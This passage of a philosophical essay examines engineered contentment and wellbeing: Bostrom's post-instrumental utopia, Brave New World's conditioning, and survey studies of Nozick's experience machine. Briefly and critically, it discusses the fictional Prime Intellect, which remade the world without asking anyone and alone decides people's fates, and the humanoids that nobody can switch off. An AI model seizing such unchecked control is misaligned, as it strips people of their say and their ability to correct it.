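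Some readers read Suits as advice for the present. *Utopia and the meaning of life* draws the lesson that people should look for challenges to overcome for their own sake, and The Marginalian (2026) relates the goals of games to life. That advice is easier to follow in a world that also has obstacles nobody chose.

### When nobody needs your effort

*Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) supposes that people develop superintelligence safely and govern it well. Human labour becomes obsolete, and the world enters a condition Bostrom calls "post-instrumentality", in which nobody needs human effort for anything practical. Most earlier utopias were shallow by comparison, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. For example, people still got sick in them, but everyone had good free health care.

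Bostrom considers the loss of paid work the smaller part of the problem, because people could learn to live well at leisure. But much leisure has a practical purpose too. Someone who runs to keep fit has no reason to run if a pill does the same job. Someone who runs for the glow afterwards could also lose their reason, because Bostrom imagines brain implants that produce satisfaction without the person having to move, The Independent reports. Such implants also threaten Suits's games, because someone who plays chess only for pleasure could get that pleasure without playing.

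Bostrom describes five things that could still make such a life valuable. Two of them, pleasure and rich, absorbing experience, require no effort. The third is activity that people value for itself, so a pill or an implant can't replace it. The fourth is artificial purpose, meaning goals that people set for themselves or for one another to have something to pursue. The fifth is involvement with other people and their traditions. Suppose a man promised his grandmother that he would tend her grave. A robot would keep it tidier, but he would break his promise if he left the work to it, so he has a real reason to go that he didn't invent to pass the time.

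One complaint collected by Overcoming Bias is that Bostrom surveys all the possible answers and never settles on one. That is fair if a reader wants to know what such people would do all day. It is weaker against his reply to Caroline. She says there is nothing left to do except mark time, and a single remaining purpose would be enough to prove her wrong.

John Danaher's *Automation and Utopia* (2019) starts closer to the present. Danaher expects automation to weaken the link between what people do and what happens in the world, and he compares two responses. People could merge with machines to stay useful, which he calls the Cyborg Utopia. Or they could stop trying to be useful and devote themselves to games and other pursuits with small or invented stakes, which he calls the Virtual Utopia. He prefers the second, but it leaves open who would run the world while everyone plays. He had argued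 in an earlier essay, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), that a life made up entirely of games allows a kind of flourishing, though not the traditional kind.

### Danger, usefulness and a say

Readers who dislike Prime Intellect's world may be reacting to any of three losses, which are easier to judge separately. The first is the loss of danger. If the machine only healed the injured and brought back the dead, people would still grow food, teach children and quarrel about the law, but without danger they would lose some kinds of courage. Few people think we should keep some people in pain so that others can feel compassion, and it would be just as odd to keep people mortal so that others can be brave.

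Williams says that on the empty Earth, Lawrence and Caroline find each day worth working for because they can't be sure of having it. But he allows that they may wake up in Cyberspace in an unwritten ninth chapter, and that the machine may have arranged their whole hard life to keep them happy. If so, they were never in danger, and believing they were did them as much good as real danger would have.

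Suppose the machine also takes over farming, building and medicine. This seems a heavier loss, and Hurka's point about farmers implies that no game can make up for it. Friends and grandchildren would still want particular people, so nobody need become completely useless. Even in ordinary life, being useful doesn't always satisfy people. Williams compares a hunter who makes a spear, kills a deer and eats it with a lathe operator who turns cylinders for cranes and never sees the buildings they put up. The lathe operator is useful to many people but gets little satisfaction from it.

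Third, people lose their say over the world. Prime Intellect made the Change without asking anyone, and it alone decides whether the alien worlds may live again and whether Caroline may ever die for good. Keeping people safe didn't require this, since a machine could resurrect the dead and still let the living vote on the aliens. When Caroline reaches the island, she first accuses Lawrence of murdering those worlds, and she doesn't mention boredom. Williams also says that Lawrence's real failure was building a machine that stops him from fixing what is wrong.

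People who had a say could use it to get back some of the rest. For example, they might vote to stop the machine from providing medical care, so that doctors could be needed again. But human doctors make mistakes, and some of their patients would die as a result.

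## Contentment made by shaping desires: "Brave New World"

Lawrence forbade Prime Intellect to alter people without their permission, but the rulers in Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) are under no such restriction. Ten human Controllers govern its World State, and no thinking machine appears in the book. It belongs with the machine stories because it focuses on how rulers can shape desires, a subject those stories mostly touch on in passing. The Controllers decide what people will want, then give them nearly all of it. They start with the embryo, while the humanoids operated on people who had turned out unhappy.

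### How the World State makes people content

Nobody gives birth any more; staff at the Central London Hatchery grow embryos in bottles and sort them into five castes. Each Alpha or Beta comes from a single egg. For Gammas, Deltas and Epsilons, the staff make one egg bud into as many as ninety-six identical twins, then stunt them by reducing their oxygen, most of all for the lowest caste. They X-ray embryos meant for work in the tropics whenever it is cool, so that the workers will dread the cold. The Director of the Hatchery explains that the secret of happiness is "liking what you've got to do".

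Eight-month-old Delta babies crawl towards roses and picture books. A nurse sets off a siren and electrifies the floor, and after two hundred lessons the children will hate books and flowers for life. The state turns them against books because reading might undo their conditioning, and against flowers because people can enjoy them without spending money. It trains Deltas to dislike the country but to love country sports, which use up transport and equipment. The lesson about flowers isn't for the babies' own good, so it isn't paternalism in Dworkin's sense. The Controllers would reply that if the factories stopped, half of the world's two billion people would starve.

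Older children learn in their sleep. A voice under the pillow tells young Betas how glad they are to be Betas, 120 times a night, three nights a week, for thirty months, or about 47,000 times in all. Early researchers had tried to teach facts this way and failed. One boy could recite that the Nile is the longest river in Africa, but couldn't name Africa's longest river when asked. The method works for attitudes because people can hold an attitude without understanding it.

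Adults have soma, a drug that cheers them up and leaves no hangover. When a riot breaks out, the police spray soma vapour, and the rioters end up kissing one another. The Controllers send the few people who still don't fit in to islands. They once machine-gunned eight hundred people who refused to consume enough, but decided that conditioning was more reliable than force.

### Mond and the Savage

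The Savage, John, grew up on a Reservation in New Mexico, where his mother had got lost on holiday. He knows Shakespeare by heart. After she dies in London, he throws soma meant for a crowd of Deltas out of a window, shouting that he will make them free whether they want to be or not. That makes him a strong paternalist himself. The police take him to Mustapha Mond, the Controller for Western Europe, who has also read Shakespeare and other forbidden books.

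The Savage asks why people can't see *Othello*. Mond agrees that it is better than the "feelies", films that the audience can feel, but says that tragedy needs an unstable society and that his citizens wouldn't understand the play. He adds that contentment always looks squalid compared with a good fight against misfortune. This is a shrewd point against novels in general, since a reader may side with the Savage because struggle is more fun to read about.

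Mond says the Controllers don't make everyone an Alpha because they tried it, by settling 22,000 Alphas on Cyprus, and it failed. The Alphas schemed to get or keep the good jobs. Within six years they were fighting a civil war, and when 19,000 were dead the survivors asked the Controllers to take over again. An Epsilon doesn't mind dull work, so he gives nothing up by doing it. Mond claims that the lower castes, eight-ninths of the population, are happier than the Alphas. When the Controllers cut the working day to four hours in Ireland, people became restless and took more soma.

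Mond has also made a personal sacrifice for the system. As a young physicist he did unauthorised research, and had to choose between going into exile, where he could continue his science, and giving it up for power. He chose to serve other people's happiness and sometimes regrets it. Like Sledge, he is thinking of a war, and he asks what use truth and beauty are while anthrax bombs are going off. According to Farrell (2023), in *Aldous Huxley and the Rebels against Happiness*, Huxley himself entertained the idea that dictatorship and scientific propaganda were better than chaos, which may be why Mond argues so well.

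Mond and the Savage then discuss religion. Mond reads aloud from Cardinal Newman and the philosopher Maine de Biran, who thought people turn to God as youth and its pleasures fade. Mond's citizens stay youthful until they die, so they have no losses for religion to make up for. The Savage says that their pleasures have degraded them. Mond asks by what standard, since they are perfect as happy, hard-working consumers. The Savage answers, in Shakespeare's words, that a thing's value doesn't depend only on whoever prizes it. Mond objects that this is going rather far, but an objective list theorist would agree with the Savage.

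Finally, the Savage asks for danger. Mond offers a compulsory monthly dose of adrenaline, which he says has all the tonic effects of murdering Desdemona and none of the inconveniences. The Savage says he likes the inconveniences. Mond replies that he is then claiming the right to be unhappy, and the right to have cancer, typhoid and too little to eat. After a long silence, the Savage says he claims all of these rights.

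The Savage concedes too much, because a person can want poetry without wanting typhoid. Mond's defence of the castes is circular. He says he needs Epsilons because somebody has to do the dull work, but he shelves thousands of plans for labour-saving machines because Epsilons wouldn't know what to do with more leisure. If he built the machines, he could stop making Epsilons. The Alphas on Cyprus were fighting over jobs that those machines might have done. Mond's remaining argument is that any change threatens stability, but that would justify keeping almost any society as it is.

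Mond isn't entirely kind, either. When the Savage asks to join his friends on the islands, Mond refuses because he wants to continue the experiment.

### The fox and the grapes

*Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called the result an adaptive preference, a term used broadly here for a desire shaped to fit what a person has been allowed or trained to want. The fox changes his own desire without noticing, while the World State shapes its citizens' desires on purpose. Either way, as Elster points out, it is hard to justify keeping the grapes from the fox on the ground that he doesn't want them, when he stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them.

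*Brave New World* poses a serious problem for desire-satisfaction theory. Zinke observes in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that one can satisfy a preference by changing the facts to fit it or by changing the preference to fit the facts. The Controllers do both. Mond says his people "never want what they can't get", so the theory implies that their lives are going about as well as lives can.

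Richard Holton's preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's *Sour Grapes* sets out two objections to judging arrangements by whether they satisfy people's desires. The first is that if desires can adapt to anything, every arrangement satisfies them, so a planner can't use this standard to choose between arrangements. The second is that even if the fox has truly lost his taste for grapes, it seems he would have done better to get some.

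A defender might add a point for each fulfilled desire and subtract one for each frustrated desire, instead of measuring the proportion fulfilled. Suppose an Epsilon wants five things and gets them all, while Helmholtz Watson, an Alpha friend of the Savage, wants fifty and gets forty. The Epsilon has the higher proportion, 100 per cent against 80, but Helmholtz has the higher score, 30 against 5. This scoring gives the Controllers a reason not to stunt anyone, but it also gives them a reason to plant desires that are easy to fulfil. They already teach sleeping children to love flying and new clothes. If they planted two hundred such desires in the Epsilon and fulfilled them all, he would score far higher than Helmholtz.

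Adjusting desires to circumstances isn't always wrong. A pianist who loses a hand may do well to cultivate a love of teaching. Unlike the fox, she knows what she is doing and why.

### Which desires should count?

One possible fix is to count only fully informed desires, as some desire theorists do, but information doesn't rid Bernard Marx of his conditioned desires. Bernard, an unhappy Alpha who specializes in sleep-teaching, knows how many times each slogan was repeated. This knowledge helps him resent his desires, but he still feels enslaved by his conditioning and wonders what it would be like to be free of it.

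Another repair is to count only the desires that people endorse on reflection. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) doubts that this is enough, citing an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she strongly wants not to have such disobedient wishes. When she reflects, she sides with her upbringing. Lenina Crowne would side with hers too. When Bernard, whom she is dating, asks whether she wishes she were free, she says she is free to have a wonderful time. The Director boasts that the state's suggestions make up the mind that judges and decides.

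If only desires formed free of outside influence counted, none would, because nobody chooses their own upbringing. Mond says that everyone goes through life inside a bottle, and that Alphas just have bigger ones. The Savage's desires were shaped too, since he learned in his village to purify himself with pain.

Colburn proposes a narrower test. Influence undermines autonomy when it is covert, meaning that it could not explain the desire if the person knew about it. Suppose a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and people come out wanting some. They think they want it because it is delicious. Once they learn about the frames, they must either find their own reason for wanting ice cream or regard the desire as an unwelcome craving. A woman whose parents took her to concerts can know that this shaped her taste and still love music for its own sake, so their influence is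 not covert.

Henry Foster, who works at the Hatchery, is a difficult case for this test. He knows exactly how the state made him, and cheerfully tells Lenina that if they were Epsilons they would be just as thankful not to be Alphas. Yet he doesn't treat this knowledge as a reason to think again. The parents who took their daughter to concerts also left her with books, time alone and friends who preferred football. The World State has suppressed the old books, taught people to hate solitude, and offers them soma at the first sign of doubt. The difference between upbringing and conditioning seems to be one of degree. It is enormous in this case, but a strict religious school would be harder to classify.

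Even a good test of desires would miss part of what happens to an Epsilon. The staff cut his oxygen when he was an embryo, before he wanted anything, so they frustrated no desire. An objective list theorist can say that he lost the capacity for understanding. A hedonist has to ask whether he would have enjoyed life more with a better brain, and Mond says he would not.

### Freedom taken out of pity, and a cure for violence

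Mond had a famous predecessor in the Grand Inquisitor of Fyodor Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880). Ivan Karamazov tells his brother a story in which Christ returns to earth in Seville during the Inquisition. The Inquisitor, an old cardinal, arrests Christ and tells him that he gave people a freedom most of them are too weak to bear. Out of pity, the Inquisitor says, the Church has taken it away and given them bread, authority and permission to sin. Millions will live like happy children, while the few who rule them bear the burden of knowing the truth. Christ answers with a kiss, and the old man lets him go.

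Both rulers believe they have sacrificed themselves for other people's happiness. But the Inquisitor claims that people are weak by nature, and he could be wrong, whereas Mond's claim about Deltas is true because his staff made them that way. Someone could test the Inquisitor's claim by giving people more freedom and seeing how they managed, but the same experiment on Deltas would only confirm that the conditioning had worked.

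In Stanisław Lem's *Return from the Stars* (1961), people are altered for a much better reason than in *Brave New World*. The astronaut Hal Bregg returns from a voyage that lasted ten years for him and 127 on Earth. While he was away, doctors began giving children a treatment that removes aggression. People can no longer kill, but they have also lost the taste for risk and see no point in exploring space. This society can make a reader uneasy even without castes or stunted brains. The treated people can't miss what they have lost, so only Bregg and his crewmates mourn it. Their judgement isn't neutral, because they formed their tastes in a more violent age. Bregg himself eventually decides to stay on Earth. A reader who would refuse the treatment for the sake of space travel has to explain why exploration is worth the murders that the treatment prevents.

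### Huxley's second thoughts

In a 1946 foreword, Huxley wrote that he considered the novel's most serious defect to be that the Savage can choose only between an insane life in London and a primitive one in the village. The Savage ends by torturing and then killing himself. Huxley wrote that he would now offer the Savage a third choice, a community of exiles living by free co-operation, with technology made to serve people. Happiness would come second to what he called humanity's "Final End", a kind of spiritual knowledge. He had set the story six hundred years ahead, but now thought the horror might arrive within a century, under rulers whose subjects "love their servitude". In *Brave New World Revisited* (1958), he wrote that his prophecies were coming true much sooner than he had expected.

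Huxley's last novel, *Island* (1962), complicates the message of *Brave New World*. It describes a good society on the imaginary island of Pala, where parents also condition their babies. While a child at the breast touches an animal or another person, his mother strokes him and repeats the word "good". This is the Delta nursery's method with affection in place of electric shocks. The islanders also take a drug, but they use it to see more clearly rather than to forget. By the end of his life, Huxley apparently thought shaping desires could be acceptable, depending on what the desires were and whether they left people able to think.

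### Is engineered happiness the fault?

Some of Huxley's readers draw the broader lesson that his characters' contentment is part of what has gone wrong, and so cannot justify their society. Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's council on bioethics, argued in "Preventing a Brave New World" (2001) that these people have lost their humanity in getting rid of disease and grief, and are too diminished to notice. Francis Fukuyama, in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), conceded that they are healthy and happy but said they have stopped being human, since they no longer struggle, love or face hard moral choices.

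The philosopher David Pearce, who wants biotechnology to end suffering, disagrees. His essay "Brave New World?" (2000), later included in *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?* (2017), treats Huxley's society as a poor attempt at utopia. Bernard is wretched, Helmholtz is frustrated, and crowds fly out to watch the Savage whip himself. Pearce thinks that people with permanently high moods would be livelier and more inventive than Huxley's placid consumers. In a passage reproduced in *Things Go Wrong*, he writes that the idea that engineered bliss is inherently wrong rests on "obscure metaphysics as well as questionable ethics".

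Pearce is right that the novel can't settle the question, because Huxley changes too many things at once. A reader who is horrified by the Epsilons may be objecting only to brain damage. McCormick, in *Universal Utopia. An Oxymoron?*, replies to Pearce that such technologies go to those who can afford them, so differences in wealth might bring castes back. That is a good reason to worry about unequal access, but it isn't an objection to giving everyone the treatment.

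Kass and Fukuyama could answer that people may approve of such treatments simply because they have got used to them. The New Atlantis mocks a writer for finding the novel less terrifying now that techniques that once repelled people are common. Familiarity can remove a prejudice or produce an adaptive preference, and the person may not be able to tell which has happened.

We can narrow the disagreement by removing the parts of the novel that both sides condemn. Suppose every child grew up as able as Helmholtz, with good books, close friends and a gene that kept her mood high. Kass might still think such a person lacked the depth that comes from grief. If she could turn off the gene's effect for a year and compare, her judgment of her own life would be far better evidence than Lenina's, though she might feel too well ever to want to try.

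## The experience machine and the experiments on it

Robert Nozick's experience machine offers the happiness of *Brave New World* without the castes and the police. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asks readers to suppose that "superduper neuropsychologists" could give them any experience they wanted. Readers would think and feel that they were writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. He then asks whether they would plug in.

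### Two versions of the machine

In the 1974 version, companies have studied many people's lives and built a library of experiences. A customer chooses two years' worth at a time, then comes out of the tank briefly to choose again. While inside, she believes that everything is really happening. Everyone else may plug in too, so nobody has to stay out to look after others. Nozick tells readers not to worry about who will service the machines.

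Nozick rewrote the case in *The Examined Life* (1989). Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy now provide the machines, and the user plugs in for the rest of her life without a break. She forgets choosing to plug in, so she can't spoil her pleasures by remembering where they come from. If she likes surprises, she can set a random device to choose among several alternatives.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* prefers the 1989 version to the 1974 one because it compares one whole life with another. But customers in the 1974 version can decline to go back into the tank, an option the later version removes because its users don't know that there is anything to leave. Someone who refuses the later machine may be objecting only to its permanence.

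### Nozick's reasons, and two more machines

Nozick expected most people to refuse, and he gave three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person. A woman in the tank may experience pulling a child from a fire, but she has done nothing brave, and after years of floating there is no fact about whether she is brave. Nozick called such a person "an indeterminate blob" and described plugging in as a kind of suicide. Finally, the tank confines people to a man-made world, where they can feel that they are touching some deeper reality but can't actually touch it.

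Ben Bramble took the remark about suicide seriously and argued that a machine that interferes with memory in this way might replace its user with someone else. Christopher Belshaw added that an ordinary person who suddenly seemed to rival Proust would find this odd, so the machine would have to alter her drastically to keep her convinced. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues, however, that Nozick's wording implies that the same person survives.

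Nozick then imagined further machines to supply what the first one lacks. A transformation machine turns its user into whatever sort of person she would like to be, as long as she remains herself. He thought nobody would use it to become brave and then enter the experience machine, so he concluded that people want something more than to be the right sort of person. A result machine produces in the real world whatever result its user would have produced, such as curing a disease. Nozick still found these machines disturbing because of "their living of our lives for us". He suggested that people want to live their own lives, in contact with reality, and that no machine can do this for them.

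The result machine and the transformation machine are more relevant to total care than the tank is, because most guardians in fiction leave people in the real world. Aurora's dinner is real food, and the only problem with it is that a humanoid cooked it. The humanoids are a result machine that nobody can switch off, and the Hatchery in *Brave New World* is a transformation machine that other people use on its subjects before they can ask for anything. So a reader who refuses the tank only because nothing in it is real has no reason yet to object to the humanoids. That reason has to come from Nozick's undeveloped remark about machines living people's lives for them. He also noted that a single use of the transformation machine would leave people new things to strive for, while unlimited use might leave nothing. This is close to Williams's worry about mastering everything.

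### The argument against hedonism

Critics of hedonism often complain that it values the wrong experiences. Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, gives the example of Sigmund Freud, who refused painkillers in his last illness because they dulled his mind. But thinking is also an experience, and the machine could provide it. Nozick's case threatens every theory on which only experiences count, whichever experiences the theory favours.

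Philosophers usually present the argument loosely. It works best as an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a claim because it explains the facts better than its rivals do:

1. Most people would refuse the machine.
2. The machine would give them more pleasure than real life, so they aren't refusing for the sake of pleasure.
3. The best explanation is that they care about contact with reality for its own sake.
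4. The best explanation of why so many people care about it for its own sake is that it is good for them.
5. So something besides felt pleasure and pain makes a life go better, and hedonism about wellbeing is false.

For decades this argument seemed decisive, and Dan Weijers listed twenty-eight scholars who treated the machine as a successful refutation. But Nozick never tested the first premise, which is a claim about what people would do. The third and fourth premises fail if something else better explains why people refuse the machine.

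Hawkins raises a doubt about the fourth. She would refuse the machine because she would never find out what became of the people she loves, and she thinks wanting to know is part of loving them. She also thinks such knowledge is usually good for her, but she is fairly sure she would want it even if it weren't. A hedonist can therefore accept that people care about reality and can say that they give up some of their own wellbeing for it, as a parent might for a child.

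Desire-satisfaction theory, usually treated as the safe alternative to hedonism here, has a smaller problem. Some people do want to plug in, and the theory implies that they would be better off if they did. Most of those who refuse would find that hard to believe.

### How many people refuse, and why

*Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that seventy-nine first-year marketing and philosophy students answered a question based on Nozick's 1974 version of the thought experiment. Sixty-six of them, or 84 per cent, preferred real life, as Nozick thought people would.

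Many of them gave reasons that Nozick had tried to exclude. Weijers classed 34 per cent of the refusals as imaginative resistance, which in these studies means rejecting one of a case's stipulations while answering it. Some students thought the machine might break down or couldn't really make them happy. Another 10 per cent showed what he called overactive imagination, such as finding the machine "scary or unnatural". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this label is a little unfair, since the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing it. A further 9 per cent said coming out every two years would be depressing. Others mentioned their responsibilities, although Nozick had said that nobody need stay out to help others.

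These errors weaken the evidence, but they don't reverse it. If we exclude the roughly twenty-nine refusals that Weijers classified under either kind of imaginative failure and keep all thirteen acceptances, fifty students remain, and about three quarters of them still choose reality. This calculation assumes that the students knew why they answered as they did. Weijers warns that some may have immediately disliked the idea and found a reason afterwards.

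In 2018 Guido Löhr tested whether professional philosophers follow the rules of the thought experiment better than other people, by giving several versions of it to philosophers and to people without philosophical training. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found imaginative failures in 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality, against 39 per cent of the others. One philosopher wrote that he couldn't do it because his girlfriend would be sad. The philosophers were only slightly more consistent from one version to the next. They may also have a bias that other people lack, since they have read in textbooks for years that the right answer is to refuse.

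Bramble made a similar mistake in print in 2016, when he argued that the machine couldn't supply the pleasures of love and friendship because artificial intelligence was too primitive to imitate speech and facial expressions. His point about the technology has dated quickly, and it was never relevant, because Nozick stipulates that the machine can supply these pleasures.

### Waking up inside the machine

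People might also refuse to give up their present life for the machine because of status quo bias, a preference for the present state of things merely because it is the present state. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes experiments in which researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and then offered a free swap. Only about 10 per cent swapped, although roughly half would be expected to prefer the other gift.

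Psychologists often explain such results by saying that people value a gain only about half as much as they mind an equal loss. This would affect even a convinced hedonist. Suppose her real life gives her 10 units of pleasure a day and the machine offers 18. Giving up the 10 feels like losing 20, which outweighs the gain of 18, so she refuses. She would accept only an offer above 20, and her refusal of anything less has nothing to do with valuing reality.

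In 1994, Adam Kolber suggested checking for this by asking people whether they would leave a machine they were already in. Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student at the University of North Carolina, put the question to undergraduates in 2010. In his story, the doorbell rings on a Saturday morning and a man in a black jacket and sunglasses introduces himself as Mr. Smith. He explains that somebody has plugged the student's brain into an experience machine by mistake, and that the student's whole life so far has come from a computer program. He apologises and says the student can either go back to real life or stay connected and forget the conversation.

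De Brigard gave each of three groups of twenty-four students a different account of real life. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports the results:

- Students who learned nothing about their real lives: 54 per cent chose reality.
- Students who learned that they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison in West Virginia: 13 per cent chose reality.
- Students who learned that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco: 50 per cent chose reality.

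He later tried a fourth version, in which Mr. Smith warns the student that life outside is not at all like the life the student has known. Ross (2022) reports in *A Response to The Experience Machine* that 59 per cent stayed connected.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy misleadingly gives the 13 per cent figure as the result of reversing Nozick's question, without mentioning the prison. The figure represents three students out of twenty-four, and a person can value reality a great deal without preferring prison to a pleasant illusion. The first group's 54 per cent is the better comparison with Nozick's 84 per cent. The groups were also tiny. The 50 and 54 per cent results represent twelve and thirteen students out of twenty-four, so the odd finding that Monaco was no more attractive than an unknown life depends on how one student answered.

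Even so, a drop from 84 per cent to about half is large. The students divided fairly evenly between leaving the machine and staying, so a concern for reality and a wish to keep what they had probably both influenced them. Either motive alone should have led nearly all of them to the same choice. The Monaco result doesn't fit hedonism very well either, since half the students turned down what sounds like an extremely pleasant life.

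### The reversal test

In 2006, Bostrom and Toby Ord had proposed a general test for status quo bias. They had in mind people who object to raising human intelligence with drugs, and suggested asking these people whether they would like to lower it instead. If they think either change would be bad, they need to explain why the present level is the best one. If they can't, status quo bias is a likely explanation of their view.

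The variable here is how much of a person's life is real. Most of Nozick's readers would refuse to switch from a real life to an unreal one, but about half of De Brigard's students would refuse the opposite switch. Anyone who would refuse both needs to explain why.

Weijers makes the test more vivid with a story he calls the Trip to Reality. A philosopher at a conference learns that she is in an experience machine. She takes a blue pill to see what is outside, and finds a world much like her own but a little duller. Most of her friends and family are in machines of their own or don't exist. Her father is there, but after a few conversations she realises that he isn't the man she knows as Dad. She can take a red pill, which will return her to her old life and erase her memory of the trip. In Weijers's experience, far more people are willing to enter a machine in this story than in Nozick's.

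But the story also contains a good answer to the test. The philosopher misses particular people, not some amount of reality, and she would lose them by moving in either direction. Bostrom and Ord allow for this, since they accept that the losses from a change can justify opposing it both ways. Weijers agrees that it could be rational to go back for the sake of one's relationships, and thinks this helps the case for hedonism. That seems too quick, because hedonists value friends for the pleasure they give, and someone who would turn down a more pleasant life to keep her friends isn't reasoning as a hedonist.

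### Smith's objections

Basil Smith published several objections to De Brigard's study in 2011. He complained that the groups were too small, that De Brigard said too little about how he ran the surveys, and that students don't represent people in general. He also thought that De Brigard had treated relationships differently from Nozick, because leaving the machine in De Brigard's scenario means starting again among strangers. Smith ran his own survey with a more varied group in two countries, and stressed that anyone who left would have to begin a new life. According to the notes to Weijers's paper on Nozick's scenario, 71 per cent chose to stay in the machine, compared with 59 per cent in the nearest of De Brigard's versions. The similar answer from a broader group supports De Brigard's use of students, but the higher figure supports Smith's point about relationships, because stressing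 their loss seems to have led more people to stay.

Smith's most sweeping objection is that no survey can test the experience machine. People filling in a form aren't facing the loss of their whole world, so they can't know what they would choose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a calm reader may judge her own interests better than a frightened one. If Smith is right, his objection also applies to Nozick, who based his argument on what he thought people would do, without surveying them.

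Some writers prefer to look at what people already do. The Niskanen Center's *Choosing the Experience Machine* suggests that everyday choices are more revealing than hypothetical choices about spending a lifetime in a tank, and that Nozick overestimated people's attachment to reality. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, mentions users of Second Life, an online virtual world, who find meaning and fulfilment there. Their experience is evidence that simulated places can matter to people, but they know where they are, meet other real people and can log off, so they keep most of what Nozick's user would give up.

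### Choosing for a stranger, or taking a pill

Weijers tried to remove the biases one at a time. In his study, 16 per cent of students said they would enter Nozick's machine. When he rewrote the case to reduce irrelevant worries, acceptance rose by about 16 percentage points. It rose by another 12 when students decided what would be best for a stranger, and by 12 more when the stranger was already used to life both inside and outside the machine.

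In this last version, a man called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now live permanently in one or the other, and he won't remember choosing. The students had to ignore the effects on his family and friends, assume that the machine worked perfectly, and say what was best for Boris. About 55 per cent of the roughly eighty students chose the machine.

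People often cite this study as evidence of status quo bias, but Weijers attributes only 12 of the 40 points directly to that bias. Choosing for a stranger may have reduced the bias, since the students weren't attached to Boris's life. It may equally have made them more inclined to play safe and pick the pleasant option, as people do when they buy presents for someone they hardly know.

In an earlier run of the experiment, students were told that people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, whereas in the later run they were told that it only felt that way. Acceptance was about 60 per cent in the earlier run and 55 per cent in the later one. The difference is small enough to be chance, so the results don't show whether autonomy mattered to the students.

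Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven wondered in 2018 whether people dislike the tank more than the illusion. In their study, 29 per cent accepted a short version of Nozick's machine, while 53 per cent would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences. The comparison isn't exact, because the pill changes how people feel without changing what they see. Someone who takes it still has her real husband and job, but she feels more cheerful about them than is warranted. She gives up feelings that suit her situation, roughly as the citizens of the World State do when they take soma.

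A second pill, which would improve people's overall functioning, attracted 89 per cent. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to Nozick's transformation machine. The result suggests that few people object to a machine that improves them if they can then use the improvement in the world. It is weak evidence of how they would feel about a guardian that decides for them which improvements to make.

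At the other extreme, Kelly Inglis proposed a machine in 2021 that gives constant pleasure, like a heroin high, with no illusion of a life. The machine resembles the pleasure trap that Caroline warned Prime Intellect about. Inglis asked students at a Chinese university to imagine every sentient being connected to it, and only 5.3 per cent thought this would be a good future to aim for. But because the question was about everyone, some students may have been judging what is right for the world instead of what is good for the person in the machine.

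### When everyone you know has plugged in

Weijers (2018) returned to Smith's point about relationships in a conference talk, *Experience Machine Experiments*. He asked 140 Americans, recruited online, to imagine being offered a permanent place in a machine in 2062. It would give them far more enjoyable lives, free of illness, with improved versions of all their favourite people, but they would never meet a real person again. Asked what would be best for themselves, 42 per cent accepted, compared with 16 per cent in his earlier test of Nozick's own wording.

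He gave another 101 people the same offer, but added that all their family and friends had already accepted places in machines of their own and would be out of reach whatever they decided. Acceptance rose to 68 per cent.

Weijers infers that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable, because the share of people who stay out of the machine falls from 58 per cent to 32. The percentages can't support that, since they don't measure how much anyone values reality. If everybody had valued reality only slightly more than the machine, a tiny loss could have changed every answer.

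He also thinks the results weaken the machine as an argument against hedonism, but in one respect they seem to strengthen it. In both versions, the machine offers the same improved copies of a person's friends, and the copies feel better than the originals. A hedonist has no reason to care whether the originals are still outside, unless their absence makes real life less pleasant. Yet about a quarter of the answers depended on whether they were there. Loneliness outside probably explains some of the change, and loss aversion may explain more. The simplest explanation of the rest is that people want their actual friends, not just the experience of having them.

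Weijers also found that people were more likely to plug in if they were more interested in virtual reality or had felt more depressed in the past week. He described this part of the study as fishing, since he had tested many traits without correcting for their number. The finding about depression is still plausible, because someone in constant low spirits gives up less pleasure by plugging in and has more to gain.

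### Two lives that feel the same

Several philosophers have tried to repair the thought experiment by removing the choice of whether to enter the machine. Roger Crisp, who defends hedonism, described two lives in 2006. In the first, a person writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries, and is brave, witty and loving. The second life feels exactly the same, but the person spends it in an experience machine. A hedonist has to say that the two lives are equally good for the people who live them, but most readers think the first is better. Eden Lin argued in 2016 that this is the right way to use the machine, because the lives differ only in their relation to reality. Readers don't have to consider leaving their own lives, so status quo bias can't affect their judgment.

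Shelly Kagan had used the same structure without a machine, in a case much like that of the man whose friends secretly despise him. Kagan compares a happy, well-loved businessman with one who feels just the same but whose family and colleagues are deceiving him for their own gain. This example has a practical advantage over the tank, because readers know deception from ordinary life and don't have to assume that an imaginary technology works.

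Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, tested the idea by changing the story of Boris so that the machine life and the real life would be equally happy and long. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said Boris should choose reality. Seven of the eight who chose the machine explained that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant after all.

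Rowland also has an explanation for Weijers's 55 per cent. People may think that both pleasure and reality are good for Boris, but that pleasure counts for more. If so, they will recommend the machine when it is far more enjoyable than reality, and reality when the two are equally enjoyable. De Brigard's students fit this pattern, since many more of them preferred the machine to prison than to Monaco.

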